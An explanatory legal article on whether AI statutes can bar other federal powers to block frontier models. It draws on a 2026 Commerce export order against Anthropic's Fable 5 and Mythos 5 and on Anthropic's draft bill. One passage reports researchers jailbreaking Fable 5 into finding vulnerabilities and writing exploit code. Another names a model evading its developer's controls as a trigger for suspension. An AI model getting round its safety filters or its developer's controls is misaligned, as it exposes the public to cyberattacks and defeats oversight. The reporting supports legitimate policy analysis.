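# Exclusive-authority clauses in AI legislation: can a statute bar other executive actions against frontier developers?

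## What is an exclusive-authority clause?

An exclusive-authority clause makes one statutory procedure the only way the government may take a particular kind of action. In AI legislation, that action is a blocking order, which stops a model's development, release or use. These orders apply to frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models. The clause usually accompanies a new power, so Congress gives the government one power and removes others in the same statute.

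The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for a "statutory process" for blocking unsafe models. In October the press published an Anthropic draft bill that would require Commerce to petition a federal court to block a model. Under the bill, no other agency or official could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No American AI statute in force in early December 2026 appears to contain an exclusive-authority clause.

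### Where the power to give an order comes from

A federal official can compel a company to do something only with a power that comes from a statute or the Constitution. Agencies have to rely on statutes. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a report written for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that agencies are "creatures of statute" and "possess only the authority that Congress has ..."

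The rule applies to each officer separately, so if Congress authorises the Secretary of Commerce to do something, the Secretary of Energy does not gain the same power. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also takes the view that the President may not move a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another without an act of Congress. The President may, however, delegate to his officers the powers that Congress gives to him personally.

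The President also holds some powers directly under the Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that he alone may recognise a foreign state, and that Congress cannot make the State Department act against his decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President may be able to act despite a statute that intrudes on such an exclusive power. It is much harder to say whether any such power covers an order to an American software company.

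A President who invokes an emergency usually still needs a statute to act. An emergency power is one that Congress lets the President or an agency use once either has declared or found an emergency or threat. The best-known example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. To use it, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises mainly outside the United States, and must declare a national emergency. The President may then take the actions the statute lists, such as investigating, blocking, regulating or prohibiting dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

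Courts enforce the limits of that list. President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The government conceded that he had no inherent power to do so in peacetime, so the case depended on whether the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA covered tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they did not. The declared emergency did not change the result, because imposing tariffs was not on the list.

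An official who cannot find a power in one statute may well find it in another, because Congress has passed many overlapping statutes for different purposes. A frontier model has foreign users, which may bring in export controls and perhaps IEEPA. It may also have government customers, which brings in federal purchasing law. Anthropic was subject to two of these within a few months. In February 2026, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts a supplier's access to federal contracts. The June order came from a different department. Its text is not public, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the export-control statute of 2018 as the most likely basis. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that nobody designed the powers behind the order with frontier AI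 in mind. That is a fair complaint about policy, but it does not show that the order was unlawful, since a broadly worded statute can cover things its drafters never imagined.

An exclusive-authority clause is meant to limit the powers that the Department of Energy, the President and Commerce itself already hold under older statutes. Congress does not need the clause to stop Energy from using a new power that belongs to Commerce, because Energy could not use that power anyway.

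### Four wordings and one order

Suppose Congress passes an act that lets the Commerce Secretary ask a federal court to order a dangerous model off the market. A month later, the Secretary orders a company to withdraw its model without going to court, relying on an older statute that covers the case. Whether that order is valid depends on what else the new act says. The table gives four invented wordings. It also shows what would happen if a state issued the same order under its own law, because people often confuse the federal and state questions.

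| Invented wording in the new act | Commerce gives the order under an older federal statute | A state gives the same order under state law |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain grant of power:** "The Secretary may petition a district court for an order withdrawing a frontier model." | The order probably stands, though the company can argue that Congress meant the new procedure to replace the old one. | The order stands unless a court finds that it conflicts with the federal scheme. |
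| **Savings clause:** the same grant, plus "Nothing in this Act limits any other power of the United States." | The order stands, and the company loses its best argument from the new act. | The added words make no difference, since they concern federal powers only. |
| **Preemption:** the same grant, plus "No State may restrict the release or use of a frontier model." | The added words make no difference, since they concern states only. | The order falls. |
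| **Exclusive-authority clause:** the same grant, plus "No officer or agency of the United States may require the withdrawal of a frontier model by any other means." | The order falls, if Congress can bind the executive in this way and the courts read the clause to reach the older statute. | The added words make no difference, since they concern federal officers only. |

A savings clause leaves other named powers or laws in force, so it is close to the opposite of an exclusive-authority clause. A plain grant of power includes neither clause. Congress has created a careful procedure that involves a judge, but has not said whether officials may still use cruder existing procedures. A company will argue that the careful procedure would be pointless if officials could bypass it. The government will answer that Congress knows how to repeal a power and did not do so. Drafters who want to avoid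 that dispute can state whether the other powers still apply.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution ranks higher. Two federal statutes have the same rank, so preemption cannot settle a conflict between them. A bill could therefore preempt every state AI law and leave intact every federal power to take a model offline. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a preemption provision. As Bullock describes it, the draft would displace for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," but not laws that apply to everyone. This provision would not affect an order like the one of 12 June.

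Preemption and exclusive-authority clauses are easy to confuse because one bill can contain both and apply them to the same act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Preemption binds the states, while an exclusive-authority clause binds federal officials. They rest on different law, so a court could uphold one and refuse to apply the other.

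A clause can use the word "exclusive" without limiting which powers the President may use. Federal law gives the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, "exclusive jurisdiction" over suits against the government that arise from tariff laws. This provision only determines which court hears a case, though courts do enforce it. Two small businesses challenged the IEEPA tariffs in an ordinary district court and won there. The Supreme Court agreed that the tariffs had no basis in IEEPA, but it ordered their case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction and decided the question in a companion case that had begun in the trade court. An AI bill that gave one court "exclusive jurisdiction" over blocking petitions would likewise determine where those petitions are heard, without limiting the President's powers.

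### What a drafter has to settle

A fuller invented clause might read: "No officer or agency of the United States, including the President, may require the withdrawal of a frontier model on the ground of catastrophic risk except by petition under this section; but this sentence does not affect the export-control laws." A drafter could vary whom the clause binds, which acts it forbids, which reasons for those acts it covers, and what exceptions it makes.

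A clause that says "no agency" might not bind the President. Justia's *Administrative Law Cases Outline* summarises the Supreme Court's decision in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* as holding that the President is not an agency and that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act, does not apply to him. The ruling concerned only that act, but a drafter who writes "agency" and hopes that courts will include the President is still taking a risk. The risk is large because IEEPA gives its powers to the President.

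Barring any "other agency" from acting leaves a different gap. If Commerce runs the new procedure, it can still use its own older powers, and the June order came from Commerce. To prevent that, a drafter would have to make the procedure exclusive as well as the department. The drafter would also have to decide whether the clause covers states and courts. A clause that binds courts could prevent a judge from halting a model in a private lawsuit involving no officials, which goes well beyond restraining the executive.

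An exclusive-authority clause that forbids officials to "suspend" a model might not cover the June order, the event that made people want the clause. Officials can take a model off the market without ordering its withdrawal. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as requiring US approval before foreign nationals could use the two models, which is in form a licence requirement for some users. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because it concluded that it had to do so to comply.

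The drafter can list more prohibited acts, such as suspending a model, requiring a licence to release it, restricting its export or refusing to buy it, but a list leaves gaps. The drafter could instead forbid any action that has the effect of withdrawing a model. This covers too much, because a tax penalty or a denied building permit for a data centre could force a weak enough company to withdraw its model. Refusing to buy is the most difficult item on the list. A government that refuses to buy a model has not ordered the developer to do anything, but a designation that drives away federal business can hurt the developer as much as an order.

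The reach of an exclusive-authority clause can also depend on how the statute defines the stages of a model's life cycle. In the Obernolte–Trahan draft, "development" covers acts performed before deployment. The draft uses that definition for a preemption provision. If a drafter reused it in an exclusive-authority clause, the clause would protect a model during training but stop protecting it on release.

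A clause could forbid withdrawal orders issued for any reason, which would shield a developer even from orders unrelated to the dangers of AI, such as one enforcing sanctions against a foreign customer. Most drafters would presumably prefer to limit the clause to certain grounds, such as catastrophic risk. But officials choose how to describe their reasons. The letter of 12 June cited national security authorities and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. A court would have had little basis for deciding whether a clause limited to catastrophic risk applied.

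A risk threshold makes this problem worse. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would allow a blocking order only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A model that threatens 20 people would fall below that threshold. If the exclusive-authority clause covers only risks above the threshold, officials can still use their older powers against the smaller danger, and can act faster against it than against a catastrophe. If the clause covers every safety risk, no one in the federal government may block the model. Both readings are possible and both have drawbacks, so the statute should state which one Congress intends.

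An exception to an exclusive-authority clause is a small savings clause, and it can be broad enough to defeat the clause. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in a response to critics that the blocking power in the company's draft bill "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If a statute kept those powers fully intact, the government could repeat the June order even with the statute in force.

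Exceptions for state law are more familiar. Cimino also wrote that the draft keeps the states' common law on liability, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue for damages. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball has similar language about preserving state authority over uses of AI and over generally applicable laws, including consumer protection, contract and criminal law. But that language appears in the draft's findings, where a legislature records its reasons. Findings help courts interpret a statute but ordinarily do not create or preserve any power by themselves. A drafter who wants an exception to hold needs to put it in the operative text, next to the prohibition it qualifies.

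## How did the government take a frontier model offline without a frontier-AI statute?

The Commerce Department used an export licence requirement. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut out every customer because it could not tell which of them were foreign. Lutnick withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, apparently before any court had ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

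### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security. Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's filters might therefore gain some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

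Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since officials who approved the model may have changed their minds when they saw Amazon's results.

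Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Commerce did not release it, but Bloomberg published a copy four days later. The letter covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so Anthropic would have had to lock out some of its own researchers. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic does not collect its users' nationality. With that information, Anthropic could have cut off far fewer people.

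Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, notes that he stated the finding the regulation requires but left out the evidence. Anthropic had to infer from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the cause.

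The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. These results are more specific than anything the government has published, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

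The government may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the order's reference to military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does. But the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

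Anthropic's technical staff and government officials then talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it.

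On 30 June Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal the same day and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls had lasted eighteen days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for nineteen.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, their finding is hard to reconcile with the original order, which came from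 the same department. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models before release, staff to work alongside federal evaluators, and computing power for federal testing, though no statute required any of these measures.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter normally looks up an item on a public control list and checks whether its destination requires a licence. That list would not have covered use of Fable 5. A Biden-era rule had added model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in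 May 2025.

Part 744 of the regulations covers items based on who might use them or for what purpose, even if the items are not on the list. Lutnick relied on section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence. The procedure below is drawn from the text that BIS publishes and the terms of the June letter.

1. BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in one of the listed countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.
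2. BIS informs the exporter. It can publish a notice to everyone or write privately to one company, and the private version is the is-informed letter.
3. The company now needs a licence for the exports that the letter describes. Without a letter, section 744.22 applies only to an exporter that knows where its product is going. With one, the company's knowledge no longer matters.
4. The company may apply for a licence through an online portal. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.
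5. The requirement stays in force until BIS sends another letter that revises or rescinds it.

According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letters often come before a broader public rule. Secrecy and speed make sense here because a Chinese buyer who reads about a coming restriction can stockpile chips before it takes effect.

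One department can issue an is-informed letter alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so an application may get more review than the decision to require a licence.

Lutnick also cited section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the 2018 act. It provides for controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Secretary may impose interim controls on such a technology, and one example in the statute is informing a person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

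### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both sources of power apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. Anthropic's models run on servers the company controls or rents. When a user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, the weights stay on the server, so it is not obvious that anything the regulations cover has left the country. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the answers and access to the running model separately.

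Model weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have reached only the foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly. It might also have denied access to some of the people best placed to fix the jailbreak.

The government has a better argument about the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote a working cyberattack for someone in Beijing, that information would cross the border, which is an export in the ordinary sense of the word. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models and did not refer to individual answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export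 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter identified no controlled items that the models were needed to develop or use. The argument also covers only dangerous answers, which most people were not requesting. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

In practice, the order restricted access to the running model, and Commerce's past guidance counts against that restriction. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

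Whether Anthropic released anything matters most for foreign nationals inside the United States. The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released. If it has released nothing, the order had no basis for covering foreign nationals in the United States, whether or not it had one for users abroad.

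Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, which copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If enough access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison helps Anthropic but does not settle the matter, because distillation may recover far more of what is valuable. Commerce could also rewrite its definition of a release to cover distillation, but it had not done so by June.

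In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote in one chamber cannot change what a 2018 act means.

The regulations also exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exemption for both models. The government could require an export license for Fable 5 only if letting people use a model counts as handing it over, and in that case Anthropic had already handed Fable to the public. Mythos 5 is different, because only selected partners ever had it.

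The theory that access is an export seems hard to reconcile with BIS's existing rules and opinions. The theory about dangerous answers is stronger, but it would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal authority "plausible". That still seems fair if it means that a government lawyer could credibly defend the order, though not necessarily win.

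### Whether the facts fit the grounds

Even if access is an export, Lutnick had to bring the order within section 744.22 or section 4817, and each fits poorly for a different reason.

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries and lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports". The June letter applied to every foreign national. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models. It also cut off the Canadian programmers of Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that sued the government on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Neither had any apparent link to Chinese or Russian intelligence.

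The government can point to the word "diversion" in the regulation. A foreign intelligence service that wants a restricted product will rarely order it under its own name, and opening an online account through an intermediary is easier than rerouting a shipment of chips. A control limited to users who appear to be in China would probably have stopped very few spies. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the order as a whole, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. The firm objects to the reach of the remedy, which it calls "without precedent".

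Anthropic's main factual defence, that other models could do the same things, does not fully resolve the legal question either. The test under section 744.22 is whether there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain users, with no exception for items whose equivalents are already on sale. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already get from controls based only on what the model can do. Anthropic assumed the first approach, but the regulation allows the second. Even so, a risk can hardly be "unacceptable" in one company's product if the government accepts it in everyone else's, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

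Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it avoids the problem of breadth, but it has a procedural difficulty. The Secretary may control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection describes a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process.

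A government lawyer would reply that the statute expressly allows interim controls, which would be of little use if the public had to comment first. That is a reasonable reading of "interim". But the statute attaches interim controls to technology that the process has identified, so the more natural reading is that they fill the gap between identifying a technology and writing a full regulation for it. On that reading, Commerce had to identify frontier models, or something that includes them, before 12 June.

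Section 4817 also has an exception that Anthropic's customers could use. The Secretary may not use the section to control anything described in a part of IEEPA that protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 explicitly applies it to this power. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Nobody yet knows whether a court would agree.

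### Notice, hearing and the case for acting first

Anthropic received no formal notice before the letter and no hearing after it. The representatives asked Lutnick whether anyone had given the company the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide. An ordinary licensing system would set out the answers in advance. In June Anthropic had to negotiate them while its two newest products earned nothing. Legion's lawsuit was unlikely to bring a quick answer, because Congress has sharply limited lawsuits over export decisions.

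Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the export lawyer's argument that officials who believe foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability should stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later. Hoefer similarly argues that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. A mistaken shutdown costs money and can end within days, while a mistaken delay might let an attacker into a hospital network or a power grid. On this view, a hearing before the order would have defeated its purpose.

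That is a good argument for a short emergency order, but a much less convincing defence of the two and a half weeks that followed. Officials could have given Anthropic a written account of the evidence on Monday morning without weakening the order, and they could have stated what would end it. Speed also mattered less if Anthropic's tests are right and older models could produce the same exploit, because the shutdown then denied attackers very little. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who were repairing software.

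### Governing by letter

Within eighteen days, the order had produced a stronger filter, promises from Anthropic and an agreed way to release Mythos 5 to companies that defend important infrastructure. Congress or an ordinary rulemaking probably could not have achieved the same in that time.

Export law gave Commerce power over foreign users, which became power over everyone because Anthropic lacked nationality data. A company that checks passports could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving every American customer, including criminals. Even if a future model is dangerous in anybody's hands, an export order will not take it off the domestic market unless the developer cannot sort its users by nationality. It is strange for public safety to depend on that, and developers may collect more personal data to protect themselves from the next order.

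The letter also put pressure on companies that never received one. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement under which developers may show the government their models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies can still decline the arrangement, but they risk losing their foreign customers overnight if they do, so it is voluntary only in a limited sense.

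Hoefer warns that one-off decisions like this can become a rule that nobody proposed. There is already some sign of this, because developers have to guess from a single case what will prompt a letter. A reported jailbreak was enough once, but they do not know how severe it has to be or whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon played a part. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to all. When a Republican member asked about regulation, Kessler said he did not think more of it "equates to more national security".

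Anthropic and the administration both had reasons to avoid a court. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily do so with its best models switched off, while the administration, as Rozenshtein notes, risked shaking confidence in the whole American AI industry. Their settlement left the legal theory untested. Lutnick's 30 June announcement withdrew the controls because of BIS's new evaluation of the risk. He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to impose them, so the department can send the same letter to another developer unless Congress passes a statute that displaces the export power.

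## What do the AI bills say about the government's other powers?

Anthropic's draft appears to be the only AI proposal that circulated in Washington in late 2026 with an exclusive-authority clause, and no member of Congress has introduced the draft. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, and would bar other federal officials from suspending one. Three rival proposals would also let the government block models, but they appear to add that power to the powers officials already have.

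### The draft and its gaps

Politico published the draft on 16 October. It is 37 pages long and is marked "Last edited 9/29/26", according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). Rijo treated its origin as unverified because it has no sponsor or bill number and does not contain the word "Anthropic". Its origin is now in little doubt, because an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), and Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, publicly defended it. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's policy proposals would look like as a bill.

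The draft is unfinished, and two of its gaps matter for an exclusive-authority clause. The findings section is empty, so it would not help a judge decide whether Congress meant to displace an older power. Most of the draft also refers to an "[Enforcement Authority]" in brackets, although the definitions name the Commerce Department. The effect of a clause that bars every "other" department depends heavily on which department is the exception. If a congressional office gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and changed nothing else, Commerce would become one of the barred departments, and the clause might reach the export-control power behind the June order.

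The draft covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California's frontier-AI statute, SB 53. The count includes operations used later to fine-tune or modify the model. The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and divides developers into two tiers based partly on a $500 million revenue test.

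A low computing threshold usually makes a safety law stricter, since more companies have to publish safety plans and submit to evaluation. If the law also has an exclusive-authority clause, a low threshold protects more companies from action by the rest of the federal government. If the clause covers every frontier model, a developer gains that protection when training starts, before any outside evaluator has seen the model.

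### From evaluation to court order

The blocking procedure would normally start with an independent evaluator. Evaluators would register with Commerce and assess the most powerful models every 180 days. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce.

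Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any federal standard. He quotes Bullock's prediction that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This would matter less if Commerce had other good sources of information about what happens inside a laboratory, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would. He thinks the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source.

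Even with the evaluator's report, Commerce could get a model suspended only by petitioning the federal district court in Washington and making its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. Cimino describes the petition as "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", whereas Hashim stresses that the department's case must be separate from anything an evaluator has said. These accounts are compatible if the report counts as evidence but is not enough by itself to support the petition. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls lasted.

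The danger would have to be imminent, cross the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from one of three causes. Politico listed these as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Commerce could hardly have met this test in June. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, which is not one of the three causes. He might have argued instead that the jailbreak made a cyberattack likely. A single exploit in widely used software can do more than $1 billion in damage. But he would have found it much harder to show that such an attack was imminent and would come from this model.

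Cimino defends the threshold by saying that Anthropic took it directly from California law. The figures are the same, but California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency statute and uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and describe in its safety plans. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may act. Omitting a smaller risk from a published plan does not itself endanger anyone, but a high threshold for court orders leaves that risk in place unless another official can deal with it. California's definition also requires a "material" risk, but not an imminent one. Cimino has since accepted that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

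The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. Courts often give some weight to an agency's factual and technical judgments, especially in national security cases, but under the draft the judge would have to form an independent view of how dangerous the model was. This rule helps the developer most when the evidence is technical and incomplete, because the developer knows its own model much better than the department does. The rule is also the draft's clearest protection against an order like the one in June, which stated a conclusion about risk without giving the evidence for it.

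The court would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI-safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This objection is slightly overstated, because a court would already have to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage before granting the petition. But the instruction to consider the harm of an order does suggest that a judge could find such a risk and still refuse the order because a shutdown would do too much harm. The draft could have adopted the ordinary test for an injunction, under which judges weigh the harm on both sides.

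Cimino says that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can now against urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that weighing costs and benefits makes sense for those ordinary dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also points out that workplace-safety law lets the Labor Secretary get a temporary order without notice to the employer. A bill that followed that example would let Commerce stop a model for a few days before the developer had a hearing.

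The workplace example gives Anthropic even less support on exclusivity. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 does not make the Labor Secretary the only official who can deal with a dangerous workplace. It even exempts working conditions that another federal agency already regulates under its own statute. Congress can therefore require an official to seek an emergency order in court without taking powers away from anyone else, so the draft's exclusive-authority clause needs a separate justification.

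### What the clause takes from other officials

The clause reportedly bars any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, this means Commerce would effectively be the only agency capable of stopping a model. But Cimino said that export controls and other national-security authorities would survive, which suggests the clause is much narrower. He also wrote that the risk threshold does not restrict "any of the other tools that the government has" to protect the public.

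Even if Cimino is right on both points, the draft could still remove a good deal of the government's power. Neither a new right to petition a court nor a threshold for using it replaces existing powers by itself. Any removal would come from the separate clause about other officials, which he did not discuss in those passages. It is more useful to ask whether the reported wording would forbid particular orders.

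On the reported wording, Cimino is probably right about export controls, because Commerce is not an "other" department and a licence requirement is not, in form, a suspension. If Commerce sent a second letter like the one of 12 June, Anthropic's lawyers could still argue that the department may not use a letter to avoid the court procedure that Congress designed for it. They would have to base this argument on the structure of the statute rather than its words about other departments.

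Suppose the Secretary of War ordered a developer to stop deploying a model, under a statute that allowed it. On any ordinary reading, the clause forbids this order, even if the reason is national security, because the Secretary is an officer of a department other than Commerce and the order suspends deployment. For Cimino's statement to hold here, the draft would need an exception for national-security powers. He did not point to one in his reply, although quoting it would have been the easiest way to answer his critics.

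An order from the President under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, is harder to classify. The answer depends partly on whether the President counts as an "officer" and partly on what the order restricts. A ban on serving customers in one country would leave the model running everywhere else. A ban on serving any foreign customer would come closer to a suspension, and in June a restriction of roughly that kind cut off everyone's access to the models.

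The clause could also reach agencies outside national security. If it covers suspensions for any reason, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, could not order a company to take down a chatbot that tricked people into buying things. Rijo reports that the draft would let states keep their consumer-protection laws, so California might be able to stop the chatbot even though the federal government could not. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended this. A court would probably try to limit the clause to the dangers covered in the rest of the draft, but it would be safer for the drafters to write that limit into the clause.

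"Internal use" may be the most important part of the clause. Developers often run a new model inside the company before they release it, and they increasingly use such models for their own research. Export controls apply to this use mainly when foreign employees are involved. If the danger is that a model might evade its developer's controls, intervening at public release may be too late. Under the draft, Commerce could ask the court to stop internal use, but no other federal department could order a developer to stop.

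The reported wording therefore supports Cimino's statement on export controls but not on other departments' national-security powers. A savings clause for all such powers would make the text match his statement, but it would remove most of the protection that Anthropic wanted.

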